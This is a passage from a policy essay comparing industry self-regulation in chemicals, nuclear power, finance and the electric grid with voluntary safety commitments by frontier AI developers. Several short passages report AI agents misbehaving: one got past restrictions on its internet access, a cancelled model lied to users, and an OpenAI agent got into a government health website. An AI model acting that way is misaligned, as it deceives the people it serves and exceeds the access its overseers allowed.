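King and Lenox proposed that effective self-regulation may need penalties administered by "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a member and have no stake in protecting it. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, that successful programmes draw on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that many also use impartial checks. The studies of certification suggest that checks alone are not enough.

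### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, reporting what the models could do, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched what the companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that they had met each one.

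The 16 companies scored 53 per cent on average. The seven that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69.0 per cent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83.3 per cent and Apple last with 13.3 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. This is the opposite of the adverse selection in Responsible Care, but it doesn't show that the Forum improved its members' conduct.

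These scores measure disclosure rather than conduct. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company may protect its weights well and have good security reasons not to explain how. Some commitments also made little sense for signatories that mostly didn't build their own models. Most importantly, nobody scored similar companies that had not signed, so the study cannot show whether the commitments changed behaviour.

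The next round of promises, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, is easier to check. Sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks explaining how they will measure severe risks and what they will do if a model crosses a danger threshold. FE News' *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments* lists the signatories and gives the deadline as the Paris summit in early 2025. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counts 13 organisations that had published a framework by October 2025. They included ten of the original 16, among them all the leading American developers. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had not published one. Most of the companies therefore kept their promise, which was clear and fairly easy to keep, and some laws have since made such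 frameworks compulsory.

The Seoul signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, which is a much more demanding commitment. But each company sets its own thresholds and can revise them.

### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

Several of these frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor is less careful. The justification is based on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. If a rival's model already gives anyone who asks detailed help with a cyberattack, a second developer that blocks such requests may protect nobody, but it still pays for the safeguard and loses some customers.

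Williams and colleagues found clauses that explicitly or implicitly allow this comparison at six or more companies. The wording changed considerably between 2023 and October 2025:

- **Anthropic**'s original policy in 2023 allowed for looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with the government. A version from October 2024 broadened this, and the wording remained in the May 2025 revision. If another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own. It would then argue for US regulation to bring the overall risk down.
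- **OpenAI** had no such clause in its first framework and added one in April 2025. It could adjust its requirements if a rival released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, but only if this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the rival.
- **Google DeepMind** wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It deleted that line in September, but could still adjust the security for a model that was no more capable than less secure models already available to the public.
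- **Meta, Microsoft and Amazon** compared their models' dangers with those of existing tools, which may include competitors' models.

Williams and her colleagues have several objections. A developer rarely knows how capable a rival's unreleased model is or what safeguards it has. It may be unsure how capable even its own model is. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold for stricter protection. Some harms also grow with the number of users. If a small company's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and a large company then drops its own safeguards against such advice, many more people will be exposed to it.

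Small concessions can also add up. Suppose developers take turns relaxing their safeguards, and each change raises the total risk by 5 per cent, which everyone regards as negligible. After ten such changes, the risk is 63 per cent higher.

These clauses may make a developer more willing to make a strict promise, because it knows it won't be bound by the promise after everyone else has defected. In a stag hunt, "I will if you will" is a sensible policy, and the prospect of retaliation may discourage the first defection. But a developer that retaliates by dropping its own safeguards endangers the public as well as its rival, so it would be better to punish the defector in some other way.

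Even without the power to punish, a collective body could reduce the danger of clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards if a competitor's are weaker. Its auditors could check whether the competitor's safeguards really were weaker, which no developer can reliably judge from outside, and the developer would have to wait for their finding before relaxing its own.

### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

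Two international declarations added promises in late 2026. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the countries as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in.

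ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the terms. Developers promised to tell the public about their models' known capabilities, limitations and risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and build ways to shut them down. Signatories would put non-sensitive evaluation results in a shared public repository and strengthen early warnings about serious incidents. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

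The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. A Haber's list does not include xAI either. Companies that stay out will still be able to read the public repository, so they can free-ride on that part of the agreement, but signatories can choose whom to warn. A missing signature is not proof of carelessness, since Google is helping to set up SAFA and Microsoft, which did sign, is not one of SAFA's three founders.

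Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French announcement set no timetable or penalties. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said he had nothing against the declaration but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

The Dumfries House Principles, launched in December, commit the companies to even less. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published the ten principles after confidential discussions with AI companies, officials and academics. One is that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design", quoted in WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). Another is that red lines on biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems should require international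 agreement. According to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), the companies helped draft the principles, which include no duty to report progress, but none has formally signed them.

The principles have no formal membership. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia sent representatives to the launch, and press reports do not list Meta or xAI among the guests. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but said that engineers now had to put them into practice, including by making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) quotes his statement in full.

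### Free-riding or vague promises?

Free-riding is hard to prove when a programme doesn't specify what each company must do. The pollution code in Responsible Care called for "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount, so a member could pollute more than a comparable outsider and still comply. The White House commitments were so loosely worded that the two people scoring each company initially disagreed on about a quarter of the indicators. Some apparent broken promises may therefore only be different readings of the same commitment.

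Vagueness is sometimes deliberate. Companies that expect to be held to a promise have a reason to keep it vague, because it is easier to keep an expensive duty out of a code than to break it later. King and Lenox add that a body whose members mainly want to protect a shared reputation can work on public perception instead of the underlying problem. However, in 2023 nobody knew how to write a precise test for many of AI's dangers, and a precise but wrong standard could have been worse than a vague one.

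A better way to look for free-riding is to ask which promises companies keep. If free-riding explains their behaviour, they should keep the promises that benefit them and neglect those that mostly help other people. In the White House study, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share safety information with the government, and for half of the companies there was no evidence of rewards for outsiders who report faults. Responsible Care has a similar split between accidents and pollution. The weak scores on protecting model weights fit this explanation less well. Developers have strong commercial reasons to stop thieves from copying their products, so these scores probably reflect secrecy more than neglect.

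Companies can also withdraw a promise instead of breaking it. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* gives the example of Google, which said in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance and dropped the pledge in 2025, citing competition and a more complex world. Wildeford still thinks voluntary commitments are a useful step towards regulation, as they were for airlines, whose associations worked out safety practices before governments made them compulsory. But he doubts that AI will develop slowly enough for the same gradual process.

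The strongest evidence against the free-riding explanation is OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to release the model in October, and it improved on earlier models in some respects, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic launched a new model on the same day, so OpenAI was giving an advantage to a close competitor. OpenAI had also paused training on its most capable models after an agent got past restrictions on its internet access, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026).

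This was an expensive decision, and no rule required it, but OpenAI was under outside pressure. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from deploying new models without external safety checks, and that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. Paying customers would also have objected to a model that lied to them. OpenAI's own staff decided that the model was not good enough. No collective body has yet told a frontier developer to hold back a model that the developer thought was ready.

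## Nuclear power: peer inspection backed by licences and insurance

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 to inspect one another's nuclear plants, and every company that runs a nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it ever since. INPO grades each plant, and it once helped to force out the two most senior executives of a company that had ignored its warnings. It works alongside a regulator that can close a plant and an insurer that reads the inspection reports.

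### Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The meltdown had very minor effects on health, but it remains the worst commercial nuclear accident in US history, according to *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* (Nilsen, 2026).

Eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a safety valve had stuck open in much the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Jack Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, writes that a shift supervisor there went against his training, worked out what was happening and prevented any damage. Nobody passed the lesson on, so the operators at Three Mile Island did not know that they only had to isolate the valve.

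President Carter appointed the Kemeny Commission to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. It criticised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, for concentrating on licensing at the expense of safety (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, 2026). The commission also influenced the industry's decision to regulate itself, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Companies had realised that an accident at any plant would affect them all. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, gives two less lofty reasons for its success in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015). INPO had a strong leader in W. S. Lee of Duke Power, and the industry gave companies an ultimatum to join.

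In 2007 INPO had about 360 staff and a budget of $81.6 million, mostly from members' dues. About a third of its technical staff were on loan from the industry, typically for 18 to 24 months. Its board consisted entirely of electricity executives, and its advisory council was mainly outsiders. INPO does not lobby for nuclear power, because it thinks this would damage its credibility.

### How an inspection works

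INPO inspects each plant about every two years. It writes the standards together with its members, so managers know in advance what the inspectors will look for, and Ellis compares the result to an open-book quiz. The standards often go beyond what the law requires. INPO's report describes the process:

1. A team of 15 to 20 people studies the plant's data before the visit. It includes reactor operators and other specialists from different companies, and an industry executive who acts as an adviser.
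2. At the plant, the team watches people at work in operations, maintenance, engineering, radiation protection, chemistry and training. It tests operators in a simulator and examines whether managers put safety first.
3. The team presents its findings to the company's chief executive at an exit meeting. INPO also gives the chief executive a private rating of the plant, from 1 (excellent) to 5, which means that the margin of safety is substantially reduced.
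4. The company commits itself in writing to specific corrections, which become part of the final report.
5. Later inspectors check whether the corrections worked. A plant with a poor rating can expect extra visits and an earlier full inspection.

The ratings also matter at the meetings chief executives hold several times a year. They must attend when the group discusses plant inspections, and the heads of badly performing plants have to explain themselves to the others. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal in 2010 that INPO was "80 percent more serious" than any other organisation he was involved with. He said he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear plant, but knew less about its coal plants.

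Claims Journal concluded that INPO works because of this private criticism and the involvement of chief executives, rather than because of federal authority or costly penalties. The executives it interviewed were well placed to judge, but they had all worked under a regulator and an insurer that could impose such penalties, so their experience cannot show how well peer pressure would work alone.

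### Where the regulator and the insurer come in

INPO has few sanctions of its own. If a member will not fix a serious problem, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the member's chief executive and then its board. As a last step, INPO can suspend the company's membership, though by 2007 it had never suspended a member. According to INPO's report, suspension would significantly affect a company's ability to keep operating, partly by making it hard to get insurance.

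The NRC can revoke a plant's licence or order it to shut down. It does not automatically do either when INPO gives a plant a bad rating, and INPO does not routinely send the NRC its ratings. INPO does encourage plants to show their reports to NRC staff, and if it finds a fault that a company is legally required to report, it must make sure the NRC hears about it.

The two bodies are more closely connected in training. The National Nuclear Accrediting Board, which INPO supports but does not control, accredits each plant's training for 12 groups of staff, from shift managers to chemistry technicians. It reviews each programme every four years and can put one on probation or withdraw its accreditation. At most two of the five people on a sitting board may come from electricity companies. The NRC relies on this system instead of building its own. In Camacho (2026), *A critical moment for the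 nuclear safety policeman*, former NRC official Scott Morris describes this as delegating some of the agency's regulatory authority.

INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but insurance makes it hard to leave. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to require cover for the cost of stabilising and cleaning up a damaged plant. Each site now needs at least $1.06 billion of this cover, and only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) currently sells it, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. NEIL, a mutual insurer owned by the companies it insures, reads INPO's inspection reports for anything that might affect whether it can insure a member. In 1984 it made access to these reports a condition of insuring Philadelphia Electric. Ellis lists insurance rates among the pressures on INPO's members, and Devanney says it would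 be nearly impossible to insure a plant outside INPO. A company that left would therefore risk losing the insurance the NRC requires.

NEIL's members also have money at stake in one another's plants. If losses exhaust its funds, NEIL can demand up to ten times a member's annual premium, although it has never done so, as Captive International reports. NEIL's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2014) set a premium of $4.785 million for the South Texas Project nuclear plant, with a possible extra charge of $47.85 million.

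### How the Price-Anderson Act shares the cost of an accident

A separate system, under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, makes reactor owners liable for harm to the public but limits how much they have to pay. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of cover. A pool of commercial insurers provides the first $500 million for each site. If the damage is greater, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally, up to $158 million a reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, this second layer comes to about $15 billion. A possible 5 per cent surcharge raises the limit to $165.9 million a reactor, and the total from both layers to $16.3 billion.

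No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so paying the full contribution would take about seven years. Damage could exceed the total, in which case Congress would decide whether and how to pay the rest. The Fukushima accident, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, while the US limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion. Opponents of the Act see the limit as a subsidy because it shields the industry from part of the cost of its worst accidents.

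The Act gives every owner a reason to care about other plants, but does less to make an owner careful with its own. The company that causes an accident pays the same amount per reactor into the second layer as every other company. If a precaution reduces the expected claims on that layer by $10 million, the owner of a single reactor saves only about $105,000, and the owners of the other 94 reactors save the rest. Each firm in the worked example of five AI developers bore a much larger share of the loss, one fifth. Nuclear operators have other reasons to be careful, including the value of the plant itself, but sharing the cost of the second layer makes free-riding worse unless somebody also inspects the plants.

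### Peach Bottom

Joseph Rees's 1994 study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes a case in which INPO used the regulator's power against a member, Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a long letter, which became public after Philadelphia Electric's president, John Austin (1988), forwarded it to the NRC.

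INPO told the company in December 1984 that Peach Bottom's performance was declining. A year later it gave the plant a 5, its lowest rating. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low" and met him privately, but found management defensive. Another inspection in October 1986 found some improvement, and INPO raised the rating to 4.

Five months later, on 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. It had confirmed reports that operators had slept on duty and sometimes left the control room area unattended, as Stello (1988) explained in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*. INPO's inspectors had seen signs of a bad attitude among the staff but had not discovered these lapses. Six General Electric engineers working at the plant reported them to the NRC after the company's managers failed to act on their complaints.

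The company then blamed the plant's operators. INPO thought the fault lay at headquarters, and told a committee of the company's board so in August 1987. It warned that the recovery plan might satisfy the NRC but that any improvements were unlikely to last. In September the NRC also rejected the view that the problems were mainly at the plant, and INPO's next inspection returned Peach Bottom's rating to 5. When the inspection team presented its findings, the chief executive asked why it was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

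Pate wrote to the board committee on 11 January 1988. He called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while nobody at headquarters had. He also asked the company to show the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the chairman of the NRC. Austin forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January and resigned five days later. The chief executive, Lee Everett, retired in April. Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, attributes Everett's departure directly to INPO's criticism. The NRC approved a restart in April 1989.

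Peach Bottom is good evidence that peer pressure can fail when nothing backs it up. INPO had identified the problem more than two years before the shutdown, and had tried low ratings, private meetings and personal letters. Losing the use of its plant finally hurt the company. A company spokesman put the cost of the shutdown at $300 million, 240 times the $1.25 million fine that the NRC proposed.

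It is less clear how much INPO added. Before Pate wrote his letter, the NRC had criticised the company's management in a June 1986 report, closed the plant on information from sources other than INPO, and rejected the company's explanation. The executives might have had to leave anyway. But the letter would have made it awkward for the NRC to let the plant restart under the same executives, and it gave the board a detailed judgement from experts with no interest in harming the nuclear industry.

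### Did INPO make plants safer?

American nuclear plants became much safer and more reliable after 1979. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 per cent of the electricity it could have produced at full power all year (its capacity factor) and had six automatic emergency shutdowns, or scrams, a year. By 2007, according to INPO's report, the median capacity factor was above 91 per cent and most plants had no automatic scrams in a year. Workers' collective radiation dose and the industrial accident rate had both fallen to a seventh of their 1980s levels.

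INPO probably deserves some of the credit. Camacho cites 1998 modelling from MIT, which found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, told him that INPO's inspections are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Devanney thinks INPO has become bloated and serves the large electricity companies, but he still considers it far more effective than the NRC.

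But economists cannot measure INPO's effect as they measured Responsible Care's, because every American operator joined, leaving no outsiders to compare them with. The regulator also changed at the same time. After Three Mile Island, the NRC stationed two inspectors permanently at every plant, tightened its rules for training and emergencies, and began to collect operating data systematically. Longstreth and colleagues report that the NRC issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. In 2000 it introduced a system that matched its response to the seriousness of each fault.

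The rise in capacity factors is weaker evidence about safety than it looks. American plants started well behind those of France, Japan and Germany, so they had plenty of room to improve. Devanney attributes much of the rise in the 1980s to growing demand for electricity after a period of overbuilding. Companies also had a financial reason to make their plants more reliable, much as chemical companies had good reason to prevent explosions. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple scram costs about $10 million, so six a year would cost a plant $60 million. The improvement therefore does not show that INPO overcame free-riding.

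INPO has also missed serious faults. In 2002, after more than two decades of its inspections, the Davis-Besse plant turned out to have a badly corroded reactor vessel lid. INPO blamed a poor safety culture, which its inspections should have caught. It then wrote a report on the lessons, and every American plant carried out the recommendations. The industry responded better than it had after the valve stuck open at the same plant in 1977.

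### Why shared liability was not enough before 1979

Sharing the cost of accidents did not lead American nuclear operators to police one another effectively before Three Mile Island. Congress added shared liability to the Price-Anderson Act at the end of 1975, and it took effect in August 1977. For the year and a half before the accident, every large reactor's owner was liable for part of the damage from a serious accident anywhere in the country, but the industry built no effective body to prevent one.

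One explanation is that the liability was new and small. Each reactor's contribution was then only $5 million, and an accident large enough to require it seemed unlikely. Devanney argues that operators realised only after Three Mile Island that they were insuring one another.

No operator had to contribute to the shared layer of insurance after Three Mile Island, however, and none has since. Claims and legal costs eventually came to about $71 million, and commercial insurers had $140 million of cover available in the first layer. But operators had seen that one company's accident could turn the public against all of them and bring stricter regulation. Shared reputation and the threat from government therefore explain INPO's founding better than shared liability does.

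Insurance may still have helped to keep INPO strong once it existed, by making it risky to leave and by giving NEIL a use for INPO's findings. But the history gives little reason to expect that a law on shared liability would be enough to make AI developers build an effective collective body before a serious accident.

### The reactor start-ups of 2026

Dozens of new companies, many of them founded by Silicon Valley entrepreneurs, want to build reactors. The Department of Energy has a pilot programme to get some of these reactors running quickly. In April 2026, Camacho found that only one of nine companies in the programme, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. The number of companies in the programme is uncertain, since POWER's *State of the Nuclear Industry 2026* (2026) counts ten.

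Few of the companies had refused outright. Oklo, which OpenAI's Sam Altman supports, hoped to join as early as 2026. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might join INPO's programmes. An adviser to Aalo said it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. INPO already had 11 reactor suppliers in its scheme, including established firms such as Westinghouse, and had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies.

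This is an imperfect test of whether companies will join a safety body voluntarily, because the supplier scheme differs from operators' full membership, INPO designed its methods for large conventional reactors, and many start-ups had only designs on paper. That last reason is weakening, though. POWER's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026) reports that five reactor designs achieved a sustained chain reaction between June and early November.

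The start-ups also face weaker backstops than the established operators. The pilot programme lets them demonstrate reactors under the Department of Energy before the NRC reviews them, but they will still need an NRC licence to operate commercially. Many of their designs produce less than 100 megawatts of electricity, too little to bring them into the shared layer of the Price-Anderson Act, so the owner of such a reactor would owe nothing towards an accident at another company's plant. The owner needs between $4.5 million and $74 million of liability insurance, and the government pays for further damage up to a total of $560 million. Most of the pilot companies have not yet joined, even though an accident at one start-up could damage the whole industry's reputation. Place expects insurers and others to put more pressure on them as they start building.

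The NRC plans to inspect existing plants less. A proposal that Nilsen reported in March would cut its annual inspection hours by 40 per cent overall. Hours would fall by 56 per cent for emergency preparedness, 48 per cent for security, 38 per cent for radiation protection and 30 per cent for reactor safety. The inspectors stationed at each plant would stay. The commissioners had not yet voted on the plan, but by May the head of the industry's trade association was telling its members that baseline inspections would fall by 40 per cent.

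NRC officials justify the cuts partly by the industry's good record. One told staff that inspections of mature programmes no longer find much. Camacho reports that Nieh makes a similar argument, citing the industry's strong safety culture. The cuts may be a sensible way to save money, but the record at Peach Bottom suggests that the industry's care depends at least partly on the agency's supervision. An NRC employee told Nilsen that the agency's inspectors had found significant problems that plants had missed. Allison Macfarlane, a former head of the agency, pointed to Fukushima, where Japanese regulators had in effect allowed the operator to police itself.

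### Offshore oil and AI

The oil industry had an accident comparable to Three Mile Island in April 2010, when an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and caused the worst offshore oil spill in US history. A presidential commission heard from INPO that summer and recommended that oil companies set up a similar organisation. *Nuclear power a leader in safety* (World Nuclear News, 2011) quotes the commission's argument that the whole industry's reputation depended on its "lowest-performing members". Oil companies also needed government permission to drill, and they understood the technology better than any regulator could.

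The offshore oil and gas industry founded the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but it did not copy INPO's model. The centre is part of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying organisation, whereas INPO does not lobby. The centre accredits auditors and collects safety data, but unlike INPO, it does not grade each operator in front of rival chief executives.

World Nuclear News identified some of the obstacles in advance. Only 26 companies owned nuclear plants, at 66 sites, while far more companies drilled for oil, and their conditions and equipment varied more. Oil executives also worried about revealing proprietary techniques. Ellis gives similar reasons why other industries have found INPO hard to copy, and adds that electricity companies had less reason to compete because they mostly served separate regions. The table compares the two industries with frontier AI.

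| Condition | Nuclear power | Offshore oil | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few companies | Yes | No | Yes |
| Similar technology | Yes | No | Broadly |
| Little competition for customers | Yes | Partly | No |
| Few trade secrets | Yes | No | No |
| An accident that shook the whole industry | Yes | Yes | Not on that scale |
| Government permission needed to operate | Yes | Yes | Not in the United States |

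AI has the advantage of having few leading developers. Their chief executives could meet around one table, and their models are similar enough for engineers at one company to understand another's. The Hugging Face break-in worried the whole industry but did not stop companies from launching new models.

Competition is a greater obstacle. An electricity company in Georgia lost little if engineers from Illinois saw how it ran its reactors. A frontier developer that let a rival's engineers examine an unreleased model could reveal its most valuable research, and the rival would gain customers if the inspection delayed the release. SAFA could use independent auditors instead, but they may know less than the people building the models. INPO's two-year inspection cycle would also be too slow for AI, since a developer can release several models between inspections.

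The experience of offshore oil suggests that a frightening accident and a government permit are not enough to produce a body like INPO when companies have secrets to protect. American AI developers also have secrets to protect, and they need no such permit. A developer that left SAFA could keep selling its models, whereas a nuclear operator that left INPO would risk losing its insurance and therefore its right to run its plant.

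## How regulators can enforce an industry body's judgements

American AI developers need no licence, so a regulator that wanted to put some force behind SAFA's findings would have to start from nothing. It could do so in four ways:

- make membership of the body a condition of doing business;
- approve the body's rules, so that they bind companies as regulations do;
- treat the body's certificate as evidence that a company has complied with the law;
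- punish a company that breaks its own published promises.

US finance and the electric grid both use approved rules, and finance also uses compulsory membership. Laws on frontier AI have so far relied on certificates and promises, which give a private body much less power.

### FINRA and the brokers

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, oversees more than 3,000 US brokerage firms and is the model for both Hassabis's proposal and SAFA. It took its present form in 2007, but its design goes back to the Maloney Act of 1938, which let brokers form an association to write and enforce rules under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Congress did not expect the SEC, then four years old, to police thousands of brokers by itself.

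Joining was voluntary at first, but the association could forbid its members to give outsiders the trade discounts they gave one another, so staying out was expensive. From the mid-1960s, the SEC directly supervised brokers that didn't join. Congress removed that option in 1983, and since then nearly every broker that deals with the public has had to belong, so a broker that is expelled can no longer do that business.

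The SEC reviews both FINRA's rules and its penalties. FINRA submits a proposed rule to the SEC, which publishes it for comment and then approves or rejects it. This can take up to 240 days. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative. A firm that FINRA disciplines can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Penalties range from fines to expulsion. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, a record at the time, for misleading customers and for failures that included system outages.

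The Constitution may require this supervision. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington stopped FINRA from expelling the broker Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought a private body probably could not put a firm out of business before any government official had looked at the case. A law that let SAFA keep a model off the market on its own authority would face the same objection.

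FINRA's effect is hard to measure because almost no brokers are outside it. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, found that about 7 per cent of US financial advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 per cent of those found another job in the industry within a year. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. The data came from FINRA's public database, so the system was evidently better at recording misconduct than at removing the people responsible.

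### The electric grid

American utilities founded the council now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 1968, three years after a blackout across the north-east. It wrote standards for running the grid safely but could not punish a utility that ignored them. Peer pressure worked fairly well while most utilities were regional monopolies. In the late 1990s, as competition spread, a panel that NERC had set up recommended compulsory standards, but Congress did not pass them.

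On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the utility FirstEnergy had failed to cut back. Its alarm software had also broken down, so its operators did not realise how serious the problem was. The failure spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. Investigators from the two governments estimated that the blackout cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion, and found that FirstEnergy had violated several of NERC's standards. Their first recommendation was to make the standards compulsory.

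Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. NERC's members still draft and vote on the standards, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve them. FERC can send a standard back, or order NERC to deal with a particular problem, but it cannot write the standard itself. Under the Act, FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise but must not defer to it on how a standard affects competition. This division of labour is sensible because industry engineers know more about the grid than the government does, but also have more reason to write rules that hurt a rival.

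In 2007 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved 83 of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation's (NERC's) first 107 standards and made them compulsory from June, but told NERC to improve 56 of them. NERC can fine companies that violate the standards, and FERC can review any fine. The limit was originally $1 million a day for each violation, and inflation adjustments have since raised it above $1.5 million. Florida Power & Light paid $25 million over a 2008 blackout.

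The law applied to the whole country at once, so there is no comparison group, but Texas provides a rough test of what happens without a binding rule. A freeze disabled power plants there in 2011, and federal investigators urged the owners to protect them from the cold. NERC responded with voluntary guidance. In February 2021 a worse freeze disabled many plants again, more than 4.5 million people lost power, and the state counted 246 deaths. The compulsory regime had been running for more than 13 years by then, but NERC could fine companies only for breaking standards it had written, and none yet required protection from the cold. FERC approved compulsory winter standards six months after the freeze.

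The electric grid is a closer precedent for AI than nuclear power, because NERC lost influence over utilities when they began to compete, as AI developers already do. Congress could authorize CAISI or a new agency to certify and oversee SAFA, as it authorized FERC to do with NERC. The main difficulty is that regulators may approve rules too slowly. The SEC can take 240 days to decide on one FINRA rule, and a developer can release several models in that time. An AI regulator would therefore need to approve general duties in advance and leave the tests to people who could revise them quickly.

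### Europe's code and Australia's plan

The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, with extra safety duties for the most capable models. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to meet them. Independent experts, rather than an industry body, drafted the code after consulting about 1,000 companies, researchers and campaigners. It still shows how a regulator could use an industry body's standards.

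Signing the code is voluntary. A company that follows it can cite this as evidence that it complies with the Act, while one that does not sign must show that its own methods are adequate. Under the safety chapter, signatories assess severe risks before release, hold back a model whose risks they find unacceptable, report serious incidents and, in most cases, let outside evaluators test the model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

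Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these companies. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta, which did not sign the code, is subject to the same duties and fines as the signatories. A company gains little by staying out of a code if the law behind it applies anyway, so legal enforcement solves a free-riding problem that voluntary bodies cannot.

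This approach can rely on poor evidence. Auditors in the chemical industry, for example, checked procedures rather than results. A regulator that accepted a certificate based on a similar audit of an AI model would spare the developer scrutiny without learning much about the model.

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would legislate to impose duties directly on every frontier AI company operating in the country, and that it would propose a new regulator to enforce them. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties: keep models secure, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish a safety framework, and respond to new standards as the technology changes. The government has promised "significant penalties" but has not set their size, defined a frontier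 company or given a starting date.

The announcement came with the findings of a review into an OpenAI agent that had got into an Australian government health website. The review recommended exploring limits on how the authorities can use what a company discloses about an incident, and the government accepted the recommendation. A company has a reason to hide an incident if its own report can lead to a fine, but complete protection for companies that report would weaken the fine as a deterrent. Regulators could protect companies that report promptly and punish concealment heavily.

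### Holding developers to their promises

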